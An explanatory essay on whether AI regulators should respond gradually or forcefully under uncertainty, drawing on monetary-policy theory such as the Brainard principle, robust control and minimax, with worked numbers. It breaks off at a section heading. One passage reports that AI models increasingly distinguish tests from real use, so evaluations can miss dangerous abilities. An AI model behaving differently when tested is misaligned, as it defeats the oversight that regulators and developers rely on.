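# Should AI regulators act cautiously or aggressively when they are uncertain?

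## What do caution and force mean for an AI regulator?

An AI regulator is a public body that makes and enforces rules for companies that build artificial intelligence. Its hardest decisions concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because it has to decide before anyone knows how much harm those models can do or how well a rule will work. Central banks, which manage a country's money and interest rates, have faced a similar problem for decades, and economists have studied it since the 1960s. People in both fields recommend "caution" in such cases, but they often mean quite different things by it.

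To a central banker, caution means changing policy only a little. In March 2019 Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, explained a decision by saying "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". *Monetary policy in times of uncertainty* (Ferrero, Pietrunti and Tiseno, 2019) connects the remark to the Brainard principle, which holds that an official who is unsure how strongly a policy works should use less of it. To many people who worry about AI safety, caution means restricting the technology early, which can require a very large change in policy. Charlie Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, describes this view (without sharing it) as restricting the development of frontier models until developers can adequately prove them safe. Bullock contrasts it with "permissionless innovation", under which the government would do little beyond enforcing existing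 laws and encouraging voluntary standards. A central banker could easily call this hands-off approach the cautious one, because it hardly changes policy.

A *gradual response* is smaller than the one the regulator would choose if it knew how the system worked. A *forceful response* is at least as large as that one. *Precaution* means restricting an activity before anyone has proved that it does harm. It limits exposure to harm, and may or may not require a forceful response. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several AI companies could not rule out in 2025 that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with extra safeguards. This was mild precaution, since the companies still released the models.

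The first two terms both depend on a benchmark, the response under full knowledge. Economists use the same benchmark. In his 2007 speech *Monetary Policy under Uncertainty*, Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said that uncertainty may leave policy "attenuated or augmented" relative to it. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) likewise treats the two as opposite adjustments to one response. A response can therefore be harsh without being forceful. For example, if a fully informed regulator would ban a model outright, then delaying it by three months is a gradual response.

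"Gradual" here also refers to the size of a response, not its timing. Central bankers sometimes separate the two. The Bank of England paper *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* uses "caution" for a smaller cumulative response and "gradualism" for the path that interest rates take. A government could respond slowly but still forcefully, for example by phasing in a complete ban over three years.

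### A target, an instrument and a miss

Economists usually study the problem in a very simple form. A policymaker uses an instrument to move an outcome toward a target, but outside shocks also move the outcome. The policymaker's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and the target, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) presents a recent version with several targets and instruments.

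Suppose someone wants to warm a room from 14 to 20 degrees by turning the dial on a radiator. The target is 20 degrees, the dial is the instrument, and a cold wind outside is a shock. If each notch adds 2 degrees, turning the dial up three notches brings the room to 20. The loss from missing the target is the square of the error in degrees, so it is 1 at 19 degrees and 9 at either 17 or 23.

For a central bank, the outcomes are usually inflation and employment, and the main instrument is an interest rate. For an AI regulator, the outcome would be something like the harm from AI, weighed against the benefits that rules might delay or prevent, and there is no agreed measure of it comparable to the inflation rate. Treating misses on both sides as equally bad is also doubtful here. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes AI governance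 as working under "asymmetric downside risk", meaning that being too lenient could do far more harm than being too strict. Central banks face lopsided risks too. *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications* (Garga, Herbst and colleagues, 2025), a background paper for the Fed's policy committee, notes that the most likely outcome is not a sufficient guide to policy when risks are lopsided.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

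*Additive uncertainty* is doubt about outside shocks that hit the outcome whatever the policy is. Suppose the weather will push the room up or down by 2 degrees, with equal chances. At three notches the average loss rises from 0 to 4. At two notches it rises from 4 to 8. The weather adds 4 at every setting, so three notches remain the best choice. In general, for a shock that averages zero and has nothing to do with the policymaker's data:

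average loss = (gap − effect × action)² + variance of the shock

The action appears only in the first term, so the policymaker can choose it as if there were no shocks. Economists call this certainty equivalence. *Uncertainty and Monetary Policy* (Dennis, 2005) illustrates it with the standard central banking example, a jump in the price of oil. An AI example would be an electricity shortage that delays new data centres, and therefore new models, whatever the rules.

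*Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the size of a known relationship, above all how strongly a policy affects its target. Suppose a room is at 14 degrees and each notch on the heater's dial adds either 1 degree or 3. After one notch the room is at 15 or 17 degrees, and after three it is at 17 or 23. Turning the dial further has widened the range from 2 degrees to 6. Brainard's argument for a smaller response starts from this effect. Jerome Powell, as chair of the Fed, made the same point about medicine, in a remark quoted by the Banque de France: when unsure of a medicine's potency, "start with a somewhat smaller dose."

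A central bank faces this doubt when it does not know how much households and firms will cut spending if interest rates rise by one percentage point. *Accounting for Uncertainty and Risks in Monetary Policy* (Bauer, Berge and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, the slope of the Phillips curve, or how strongly inflation responds to idle workers and factories. An AI regulator might know that mandatory testing catches some dangerous models before release but not whether it catches a fifth of them or nearly all.

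*Model uncertainty* is doubt about which relationships hold at all. The dial might control a fan, or the neighbour's radiator. In his speech, Bernanke describes a similar dispute from the 1970s. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps thought that monetary policy could substantially affect output and jobs for a while. Robert Lucas and others argued that only unpredictable policy moves could do so, which would leave a central bank unable to smooth booms and slumps. In AI, Bengio and colleagues report that nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cyberattacks. Restricting access to a capable model reduces the damage if attackers gain more, but could increase it if defenders do.

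The distinction between parameter and model uncertainty is not sharp, since someone could describe the cyberattack case as a single relationship whose sign is unknown. Whether the regulator can assign probabilities to the possibilities matters more for policy. Under model uncertainty it often cannot, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in 1921.

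### Three ways to choose

A policymaker who has probabilities can choose the policy with the smallest *expected loss*, which is the average of its possible losses weighted by probability. Garga and colleagues call this the dominant framework for evaluating monetary policy. Two other rules don't require probabilities. Under *minimax*, the policymaker chooses the policy whose worst possible loss is smallest. Under *minimax regret*, the policymaker chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how much more a policy loses than the one that would have been best in hindsight.

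People sometimes confuse the last two, and Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, points out that they agree only in special cases. One of Manski's examples is a doctor who must choose between watching a patient and treating aggressively. With invented numbers, the losses might look like this:

| | The illness is serious | The illness is harmless |
|---|---|---|
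| Watch the patient | 60 | 0 |
| Treat aggressively | 50 | 30 |

Under minimax, the doctor treats, because the worst loss from treating is 50 and the worst from watching is 60. Under minimax regret, the doctor watches, because watching a serious illness is only 10 worse than treating it, while treating a harmless one is 30 worse than watching it. Under expected loss, with these numbers, the doctor should watch unless the chance of serious illness exceeds 75%.

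The two rows could equally be "release the model and monitor it" and "hold it back for a year". The 50 then represents a delay that does little good even when the model is dangerous, perhaps because a rival soon releases something similar. Doubt about whether a rule works can matter as much as doubt about the danger. If the delay worked well and the 50 fell to 10, both minimax and minimax regret would favour holding the model back, and the threshold under expected loss would drop from 75% to 37.5%.

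Manski also considers a planner who can divide a population between two treatments. Under minimax regret, the planner would then use both. With the numbers in the table, a doctor with many such patients would treat a quarter of them, and the largest regret would fall from 10 to 7.5 per patient. Some AI decisions allow partial steps of this kind, such as giving a model first to a limited group of users. Others, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), do not, because nobody can recall the weights afterward.

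Central bankers who cannot assign probabilities sometimes turn to *robust control*, which means designing a policy to perform acceptably across a set of models, usually by minimising the worst-case loss (minimax). In some economic models, this calls for a more forceful policy. Dennis describes a study by Thomas Sargent in which the robust policy may react more strongly to shocks, to keep the economy away from conditions where a mistaken model would do the most damage. But Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that in their set-up, under mild conditions, a policymaker with more than one target minimises the worst average loss by doing nothing. If there is also more than one instrument, doing nothing is the minimax-regret choice too. This is because the policy's effects could be so badly aligned with the targets that acting on noisy estimates only adds error. They still prefer a reduced response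 to doing nothing, because doing nothing ignores useful evidence. How strongly a policymaker should respond when preparing for the worst therefore depends on which bad cases they include and what the instrument does in each.

### What a central bank does, and what an AI regulator could do

A central bank has three jobs that matter here. It sets a short-term interest rate, which influences what households and companies pay to borrow. A higher rate discourages spending and slows inflation, and a lower one supports employment. The central bank also lends to banks in a panic, when depositors all want their money back and banks cannot sell their loans fast enough to pay them. Many central banks also supervise banks, checking that they hold enough capital to absorb losses.

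The same central bank can respond gradually in one month and forcefully in another. *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking* (Jefferson, 2024), a speech by the Fed's vice chair, describes how the Fed did both during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. The Fed cut its rate by half a percentage point in September 2007 and then by a quarter point at a time. It sped up in January 2008 but had paused by June because inflation was rising. After conditions collapsed in September 2008, it quickly cut the rate to almost zero and took emergency steps to stabilise the financial system.

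An AI regulator has no single dial like an interest rate. It could use several quite different instruments:

- **Disclosure.** Developers publish how they plan to manage risks, or report confidentially to the government. Protection for whistleblowers helps officials learn what a company leaves out.
- **Testing.** The developer or a government body examines a model for dangerous abilities before release.
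- **Audits.** Outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety rules or the official ones.
- **Licensing.** A company needs permission before it may train or release models above some threshold.
- **Blocking.** The government stops a model's release, its use inside the company, or its development.
- **Limits on speed.** Developers must slow the rate at which frontier AI becomes more capable, a policy that goes by the name of pacing.

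Proposals often combine these. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require developers to maintain safety frameworks that meet federal standards. Developers would also undergo government examinations and government-assigned audits, and report every quarter on how far they have automated their own research. If these measures failed to prevent a serious threat, the government could ask a court to block or halt a system.

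Some of these instruments come in degrees. A regulator can ask for more frequent audits or lower the threshold at which a licence is required. A block is closer to all or nothing, although it can be temporary or cover only some uses. Less drastic instruments can also have large side effects. *The AI regulator's toolbox*, a guide to policy options, warns that licensing could concentrate the market in a few companies, hold back useful applications and make regulators overconfident. Disclosure and testing also produce information that the regulator can act on later. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) builds a strategy on this, arguing that governments should avoid overregulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear.

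### What the regulator does not know

The danger of AI models is hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap," in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a test can miss a dangerous ability. Central banks have a milder form of this problem, which economists call data uncertainty. Statisticians revise their estimates of national output for years, and Dennis cites research showing that policymakers should react less to a number the more poorly it is measured. Applied to AI tests, that advice would mean giving less weight to both alarming and reassuring results.

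The effect of a rule is also uncertain, partly because companies adapt to it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) treats regulation as a disturbance to a complex system, one that changes incentives, behaviour and the flow of information, often unpredictably. For instance, a rule that applies only above a certain amount of computing power gives developers a reason to stay just below that amount.

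The third unknown is how fast AI will advance. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. *AI Preparedness*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), notes that capabilities have advanced faster over the past three years than most experts predicted. Speed affects the other two unknowns because evidence about today's models may be of little use for judging their successors. This creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A regulator that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

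## Why can doubt about a policy's effect justify a smaller response?

A regulator that doubts how well a rule works could use more of it, in case it is weak, or less of it, in case it is stronger than expected. In 1967 the economist William Brainard showed, in *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy*, that under certain conditions the policymaker should do less. The result became part of how central bankers think. Jefferson quotes Alan Blinder, a vice chair of the Fed in the 1990s, who later wrote that it was "never far from my mind" in that job.

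### Brainard's derivation

Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, sets out the problem in one equation:

y = x − (k + e)r + u

Here y is the distance from the target, which the policymaker wants to be zero. The policymaker expects y to be x if it does nothing, and r is the size of its response. Each unit of response reduces y by k on average, but the true effect is k + e. The policymaker knows only that e averages zero and has variance s², so s is the typical size of e. An outside shock, u, also averages zero and has variance v. For a central bank, x might be the amount by which it expects inflation to exceed its target, and r the increase in its interest rate.

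The loss is y². To find its average, it helps to separate what the policymaker can plan from what it cannot:

y = (x − kr) − er + u

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus some cross terms. If e and u are independent, the cross terms average zero, which leaves:

average loss = (x − kr)² + s²r² + v

The first term is the square of the expected miss, which is zero at r = x/k. The second is the extra spread that the policy creates, which grows with the square of the response. The third, v, does not depend on r, so additive uncertainty does not affect the best response here either.

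Raising r slightly changes the average loss at a rate of −2k(x − kr) + 2s²r. At the best response this rate is zero, so (k² + s²)r = kx, or:

r = x/(k + s²/k)

With no doubt about the effect, s is zero and the response is x/k, which closes the whole gap. Any doubt makes the denominator larger and the response smaller.

Suppose x = 10 and k = 2, so a fully informed policymaker would choose a response of 5. The table leaves out v, which would add the same amount to every loss.

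| Response | Average miss | Average loss if s = 1 | Average loss if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 31.25 | 50 |
| 3 | 4 | 25 | 52 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 68 |
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 100 |

When s = 1, the best response is 4, which has an average loss of 20, compared with 25 for the full response of 5. Cutting the response from 5 to 4 adds 4 to the loss from the planned miss but removes 9 from the loss due to spread. Cutting it further to 3 adds 12 and removes only 7. This brings the average loss back to 25, so cutting too far can be as bad as not cutting at all. When s = 2, the best response is 2.5, and the full response does no better than doing nothing.

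The remaining share of the full response is 1/(1 + s²/k²), where k is the estimated effect and s is its standard deviation, so it depends only on the size of the doubt relative to the estimate. Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, gives the same benchmarks of 80% of the full response when the estimate is twice its standard deviation and 50% when the two are equal.

Critics thought that the Fed was doing too little because forecasts showed unemployment staying high and inflation staying below target. Williams, who then led the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, replied that a central bank that allows for doubt about its policy's effect will plan to miss its target, as the policymaker in the example does by 2 units when s = 1. This is a convenient argument for an institution that has done too little, but outsiders can check it. A central bank that plans to close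 only half the gap is acting as if its doubt about the policy's effect were as large as the estimated effect, and it should be able to explain why its doubt is that large.

The best response in this model never falls to zero unless the expected effect does. A very small response creates almost no spread, because the square of a small number is tiny, while its benefit is roughly proportional to its size. In the example, raising the response from 0 to 0.1 removes about 4 units of loss from the planned miss and adds only 0.01 when s = 1. As Williams puts it, "uncertainty does not imply inaction". (Minimax can recommend no response at all when the policymaker does not know which way the policy works.)

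Officials sometimes stretch Brainard's result to other kinds of doubt. In the late 1990s Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Fed, suspected that new technology was letting the economy grow faster without inflation, and he persuaded colleagues to put off raising rates, one meeting at a time. Jefferson describes this as an implicit use of Brainard's logic. But Greenspan's doubt was mainly about whether there was an inflation problem at all. In Brainard's model that doubt belongs in x and u, so it is a reason to act on the best estimate of the problem without reducing the response further.

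### When a policy's strength moves with the shock

The calculation above assumes that e and u are independent. Brainard did not present the smaller response as a general rule, as Barlevy stresses, and Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2019), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, point out that the original paper already contains cases in which uncertainty calls for a stronger one. They arise when the strength of the policy is correlated with the shock. If c is the covariance of e and u, one of the cross terms no longer averages zero, and the best response becomes:

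r = (kx + c)/(k² + s²)

A positive c means that the policy tends to be strong when the shock makes the problem worse, so it works partly as insurance. With x = 10, k = 2 and s = 1, the response is 4 if c is zero, 5 if c is 5, and 6 if c is 10. Doubt justifies more than the full response when c is greater than s²x/k. A negative c means that the policy tends to fail when it is most needed, so the response shrinks further, to 2 if c is −10.

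For the case of c = 10, suppose that half the time the shock adds 10 to the problem and each unit of policy removes 3, and the other half the shock subtracts 10 and each unit removes 1. A response of 5 leaves misses of 5 and −5, and an average loss of 25. A response of 6 leaves misses of 2 and −6, and an average loss of 20. The larger response does better because it reduces the loss in the bad case by more than it increases the loss in the good one.

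### Spreading effort over several instruments

A policymaker who is certain of an instrument's effect needs only that one instrument to hit one target. Brainard showed that using more than one helps when effects are uncertain, for much the same reason that investors hold more than one stock. Suppose the policymaker in the example has two instruments, each with k = 2 and s = 1, and that their errors are independent. The best plan is to use about 2.2 units of each. This closes 89% of the gap on average, compared with 80% for one instrument, and cuts the average loss from 20 to about 11. Having more instruments allows a stronger response overall, even though the policymaker uses less of each. A less reliable second instrument can also help. If it had s = 2, the policymaker would use only 0.8 units of it, but the average loss would still fall from 20 to about 17.

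The gain from combining instruments depends on their failing for different reasons. Williams studies a central bank that can change its short-term interest rate or buy bonds. Both affect spending through the same channel, so an error about that channel affects both, and the effect of bond purchases is subject to additional uncertainty. The central bank should therefore use the interest rate alone until the rate reaches its lower limit, and only then buy bonds.

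AI rules can resemble either case. Licensing and audits that rely on the same tests for dangerous abilities will miss the same things, so combining them adds little protection. If whistleblower protections fail, it will probably be for other reasons, such as employees not knowing about a problem or being afraid to report it, so combining them with testing comes closer to Brainard's case.

### When the effect comes from noisy data

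Brainard's policymaker starts with a belief about k and about how wrong that belief might be. In practice, officials estimate k from data and often insert the estimate into r = x/k as if it were exact. Montiel Olea and colleagues found in October 2026 that doing this can make the expected loss infinite.

Dividing the gap by the estimated effect gives far too large a response when the estimate is close to zero. Suppose the gap is 10, the true effect is 2, and the estimate's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. About one time in a hundred, the estimate will be within 0.1 of zero, and the response will be at least 100, possibly in the wrong direction, when it should have been 5. With one policy instrument and one or two targets, these rare estimates cause losses so large that the average loss is infinite. Moderate errors also do harm. When the true effect equals the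 standard deviation of the error, treating a single estimate as exact leaves the policymaker worse off than doing nothing 31% of the time.

Brainard's formula fixes this if the policymaker uses the estimate as k and the variance of its error as s². At an estimate of 0.1 the response is about 1, and it never exceeds 5, whatever the estimate. With a single target, the average loss under this rule is no higher than under doing nothing, whatever the true effect is.

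This guarantee fails with several targets because the instrument may be badly aligned with them, and doing nothing is then the only minimax choice. Even so, with one instrument, the dampened rule's average loss is at most 10.4% higher than that of doing nothing, however many targets there are. Montiel Olea and colleagues found this limit with a numerical search from a million starting points, and they proved a looser limit of 16.9% algebraically.

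They recommend acting despite this small extra risk because the dampened rule can remove nearly all of the loss when the evidence is strong and the instrument suits the targets, whereas doing nothing never removes any.

Montiel Olea and colleagues also applied the rule to US monetary policy, with targets for unemployment and inflation over five years. The rule cut the response by about 29% compared with treating the estimates as exact. They tested both approaches on 10,000 simulated data sets. In the typical case there was almost no difference, because the benefit of dampening came from avoiding occasional very large errors. But the average benefit equalled that of avoiding a miss of 0.47 percentage points on the inflation target for five years.

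Bias in the evidence is a more serious problem than noise. If an estimate might be even slightly biased, doing nothing becomes the only minimax choice with a single target too. Montiel Olea and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to prefer a noisy but unbiased estimate to a precise but biased one. This matters for AI because the companies that adopt a safety measure voluntarily are probably those for which it works best or costs least. A study of many such companies could give a precise answer that is wrong for other companies. A small trial that assigned the measure at random would be noisier but, by this standard, would be a better basis for a rule.

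### A licence whose effect nobody knows

Suppose a regulator wants to require licences for developers whose models use more than a certain amount of computing power. The lower the threshold, the more developers need a licence. As in the example, the regulator expects 10 units of excess harm without the rule and thinks that licensing one developer prevents 2 units on average, give or take 1. A regulator certain of the 2-unit effect would set the threshold to cover five developers, while an uncertain one would cover four. If the estimate were 2 units give or take 2, covering two developers or three would be equally good.

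This reasoning holds only if the same doubt applies to all the licences. For example, if nobody knows whether the licensing test detects dangerous abilities, that doubt applies to every developer, because they all take the same test. If the doubt is about how well each developer's staff would carry out the safeguards, the errors would partly cancel out, and the regulator should cover all five. A regulator should therefore check whether the doubt is shared or specific to each developer before shrinking a rule because of it.

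Regulators should not rely heavily on the exact percentages. Central banks estimate the effect of interest rates from decades of data, while the effect of an AI licence is mostly a matter of judgement, and harm is unlikely to fall by the same amount with each developer covered. A more useful feature of the formula is that the response remains proportional to the problem. If the expected harm were ten times as large, the best response would also be ten times as large, because doubt would reduce it by the same fraction. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous can therefore accept Brainard's argument and still favour very strong rules.

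The formula also applies to deregulation. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that "doing nothing" usually means keeping a policy at its current level, which need not be zero. A government that doubts its existing licensing system works is also uncertain about the effect of loosening it, so it has the same reason to loosen it less than it would if it were sure of the effect.

### Is inaction a safe baseline?

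Barlevy traces Brainard's result to an asymmetry. A policymaker who does nothing is not exposed to doubt about the policy's effect, and one who acts is. This does not make inaction safe, because the outside shock can still do great damage. The assumption is only that acting does nothing to reduce the spread of possible outcomes. That spread is:

variance = s²r² − 2cr + v

When c is zero or negative, the variance is smallest with no policy (r = 0). When c is positive, a small response reduces the variance, so doing nothing is riskier than a small response.

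The assumption fails when the size of the danger is uncertain and the rule removes a share of that danger. Fast progress in AI does not by itself make the assumption fail. If the expected harm doubles every year, the best response doubles too, but the fraction by which the regulator should reduce that response stays the same.

Suppose next year's models will cause either 20 units of harm or none, with equal probability, and each unit of restriction prevents a fifth of the harm that would otherwise occur. Each unit then prevents either 4 units of harm or none, so its effect has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. With that much doubt, Brainard's basic formula would halve the response from 5 to 2.5. That would be a mistake because restriction prevents the most harm when the danger is greatest. The fuller formula accounts for this with c, the covariance between the harm and the effect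 of each unit of restriction. Here c is 20, and the formula gives a response of 5.

The example so far unrealistically assumes that a restriction of 5 would cost nothing if the models turned out to be harmless. If the restriction has a cost equal to four times its square, the best response falls to about 3.3. A regulator that faced the same cost but knew the harm would be exactly 10 would choose only 2.5, so doubt about the danger raises the response in this example. Doubt about the rule's effect still lowers it. If each unit of restriction might prevent either a tenth or three tenths of the harm, the best response without the added cost would be 4 instead of 5. Regulators are usually uncertain about both, but Brainard's argument supports holding back only because of doubt about the rule's effect.

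The correlation could also be negative. Developers have the most reason to evade a rule or move abroad when their models are most valuable, and the most valuable models may also be the most dangerous. If so, a rule that developers can escape in either way works least well when the danger is greatest. More doubt of this kind calls for a smaller response than Brainard's basic formula gives, or for a policy that is harder to evade.

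A similar link between danger and policy arises when problems persist from one period to the next. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, shows that persistence generally makes a policy's effect and the size of the problem move together, which violates Brainard's assumption that they are independent. In its simulations, doubt only about the policy's effect led to a smaller response, while doubt only about persistence led to a larger one. In an estimated model of the Australian economy with both kinds of doubt, the best response to most shocks was slightly stronger than it would have been without doubt, though this result could change with the model's design. Still, the paper concludes that central banks need some justification other than Brainard's for moving as gradually as they do.

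Having many decisions instead of one does not reverse Brainard's result by itself. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the argument over time and finds that gradual adjustment is still best. What matters is how long problems last and how well the policymaker can predict this. In AI, a flaw that a developer can fix with an update carries over very little. A dangerous ability that other developers copy and build on could carry over for years, and nobody can say in advance how far it will spread. (Harm that nobody can reverse raises the further question of whether to wait for more evidence.)

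Leaving an AI rule unchanged may not preserve the status quo. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a licensing threshold set at a fixed amount of computing power will miss more and more models with a given ability. To keep the same level of protection, the regulator would have to lower the threshold regularly.

A weak response can also make the problem larger if people expect it. Dupraz and colleagues call Brainard's principle wise in general but argue that it can backfire for central banks. Suppose a shock pushes inflation below target, and firms expect the central bank, unsure of its tools, to respond only partially. Their expectation of lower inflation pushes inflation down further and forces the central bank to cut rates more. Its cuts can end up as large as those it had hoped to avoid, with inflation still below target. The central bank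 would often do better to commit in advance to ignoring its doubts. AI companies also plan ahead, so those that expect weak enforcement may spend less on safety, leaving the regulator with a larger problem than it had planned for.

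## When does uncertainty justify a larger response?

Brainard assumed that a policymaker can attach probabilities to how strongly a policy works. Around 2000, several economists asked what a central bank should do when it cannot, and most concluded, contrary to Brainard, that a bank that distrusts its model should react more strongly to bad news. Later work traced this conclusion mainly to what the bank was unsure about, and much less to its inability to assign probabilities.

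### Robust control and its early results

These economists borrowed robust control from engineering. In the version Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed, the policymaker starts from a single model, then applies minimax to that model and every other model that is hard to distinguish from it using the available data.

Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, illustrates the idea with a hiker who walks one mile straight from a road into a dense forest, takes a nap and forgets which way the road lies. The hiker could walk a mile in any direction and then follow a circle around the napping place, but that might take 7.28 miles. The minimax path, which keeps the longest possible walk as short as it can be, guarantees reaching the road within 6.40 miles. The hiker knows all the possibilities, but Barlevy points out that a central bank has to choose both its starting model and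 how far from it to look, and theory doesn't settle either choice. One remedy is to leave out models that clearly don't fit past data, but an AI regulator has little data for ruling models out.

*Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty* (Onatski and Stock, 2002) applies the method to a two-equation model of the US economy. The model's central bank sets its interest rate according to inflation and the output gap, which is the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce without strain. A bank that fully trusted the model would raise its rate by 2.71 points for each point of excess inflation and 1.58 points for each point of the output gap. Under one version of robust control, these responses rose to 6.42 and 2.75 points.

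The reason is the worst case, in which inflation keeps rising by itself and interest rates have almost no effect on it. A very forceful rule limits the damage in that case, but it causes large swings if the original model was right.

Even in this study, the result depended on how Onatski and Stock described the uncertainty. The 6.42 came from guarding against both bad shocks and errors in the model. When they guarded only against model errors, the two numbers fell to 3.2 and 2.3. When they also assumed that those errors stayed the same over time, the response to inflation was weaker than with no uncertainty.

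Sargent found in 1999 that a policymaker who is uncertain about how long shocks last should follow a more forceful rule, and Giannoni found the same in 2002 for uncertainty about the trade-off between inflation and output. Barlevy thinks central banks may have been unenthusiastic about robust control because such results seemed to contradict Brainard. But Brainard had studied a different kind of uncertainty, so Barlevy applied minimax to Brainard's own problem.

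### Brainard's problem without probabilities

In the earlier example, the gap was 10, the best guess for the effect of each unit was 2, and the full response was 5. Now suppose the policymaker knows only the lowest and highest values the effect could take.

For any given response, the largest loss comes at one end of the range, where the policy turns out either as weak or as strong as it can be. If one end is worse than the other, the policymaker can reduce the largest loss by adjusting the response. It should stop when both ends are equally bad, which happens at:

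response = 10 / (midpoint of the range of effects)

| Error in the best guess of 2 | True effect per unit | Minimax response | Miss if the policy is weakest | Miss if the policy is strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| −0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 3.5 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| −1.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 | −6.7 |

When the error could be equally large in both directions, uncertainty leaves the response at 5. When the policy is more likely to be stronger than expected than weaker, the response falls to 4. When it could be much weaker than expected but only a little stronger, the response rises to about 6.7. Staying at 5 in that case would risk a miss of 7.5.

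In Barlevy's account, whether minimax favours a stronger or weaker response depends on whether the policy's effect could be further above the estimate or further below it. A central bank that uses past data to set its range of possible effects will usually get a symmetric range, because it is normally as hard to detect that a policy is stronger than estimated as that it is weaker. In that case, the bank should respond as if it had no doubt about its estimate.

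The choice between minimax and expected loss still matters. Suppose the policymaker in the last row could assign probabilities, with a three in four chance that the effect is 2.5 and a one in four chance that it is 0.5. The average effect is still 2. Minimizing expected loss with Brainard's formula then gives a response of 4.2, while minimax gives 6.7. The larger response cuts the worst loss from about 62 to 44, but it raises the average loss from about 16 to 44. A regulator that argues from the worst case should be willing to say that the reduction in the worst loss justifies the increase in the average loss.

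### When nobody knows which way the policy works

If the range of effects includes negative values, the policy might make the problem worse, and the minimax response is zero. This is because doing nothing gives a loss of 100 whatever the effect is, while any response gives a loss of more than 100 if the policy backfires.

The change is abrupt. If the effect lies between 0.1 and 3.9, the minimax response is 5, with a worst loss of about 90. If it lies between −0.1 and 4.1, the minimax response is 0. The policymaker's information has hardly changed, and in both cases a response of 5 would solve the whole problem if the effect were 2. Switching to zero reduces the worst loss from 110 to 100, but gives up nearly all the benefit in the more ordinary cases. Barlevy says this has "a certain tail-wagging-the-dog aspect to it". A policymaker who thought every value in the range equally likely would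 only lower the response from 3.8 to 3.7.

The boundary of the range is also somewhat arbitrary. Nobody can say why an effect of −0.1 is possible and one of −0.2 is not, yet the answer depends entirely on that boundary. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* quotes a similar warning from John Taylor and John Williams that minimax "can be very sensitive to outlier models".

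Barlevy does not think this refutes minimax. Someone who cannot assign probabilities cannot call the worst case unlikely, and a thorough pessimist would accept the jump to zero. But minimax is a weak argument in public policy. Almost any AI rule could conceivably backfire, so a regulator that followed minimax strictly would never adopt one. A regulator would need to say how a rule might backfire, and roughly how likely that is, before using the possibility as a reason for doing nothing.

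### Problems that may last

Sargent examined uncertainty about how long shocks last. In Barlevy's simplified version, the policymaker knows exactly how strong its policy is, but not how much of a problem carries over from one period to the next.

Suppose the size of a problem is 10 this month, and the same share of it, somewhere between 50% and 90%, carries over from each month to the next. The policymaker must set its response as a fixed share of the previous month's problem and can't change that share as it learns. If it knew that 70% would carry over, it would choose 0.7. If it knows only the range, the midpoint of 0.7 still seems a natural compromise.

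But the two possible errors do not cost the same:

- **If 90% carries over**, the problem is 9 next month, then 8.1, then 7.3. The responses are 7, 6.3 and 5.7, so the misses are 2, 1.8 and about 1.6, and they shrink slowly.
- **If 50% carries over**, the problem is 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. The responses are 7, 3.5 and 1.75, so the misses are −2, −1 and −0.5, and they soon vanish.

The first miss is equally large in both cases, but the squared misses add up to about 21 when the policymaker reacts too weakly to a lasting problem and about 5 when it reacts too strongly to a passing one. The minimax policymaker therefore raises its response to about 0.77, where the two totals are equal at roughly 9.4.

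This result also appears without minimax. A policymaker that minimised expected loss would choose 0.74 if all carry-over rates between 50% and 90% were equally likely, and 0.82 if 50% and 90% were the only possible rates and equally likely. The second response is more forceful than the minimax response. Two quite different decision rules therefore move the response in the same direction, which is the best evidence for Barlevy's view.

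Ulf Söderström reached a similar conclusion in 2002 using ordinary probabilities, in a model where policy also changes how much inflation carries over to the next period. As *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* reports, Söderström found that a central bank unsure about the persistence of inflation may want to respond more strongly to reduce uncertainty about future inflation. Bringing inflation close to the target early makes the doubt about persistence matter less. If a bank leaves inflation 4 points above target and between 50% and 90% of the excess persists, next period's excess could be anywhere from 2 to 3.6 points. If it leaves inflation only 1 point above target, the range is 0.5 to 0.9 points.

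### An uncertain trade-off

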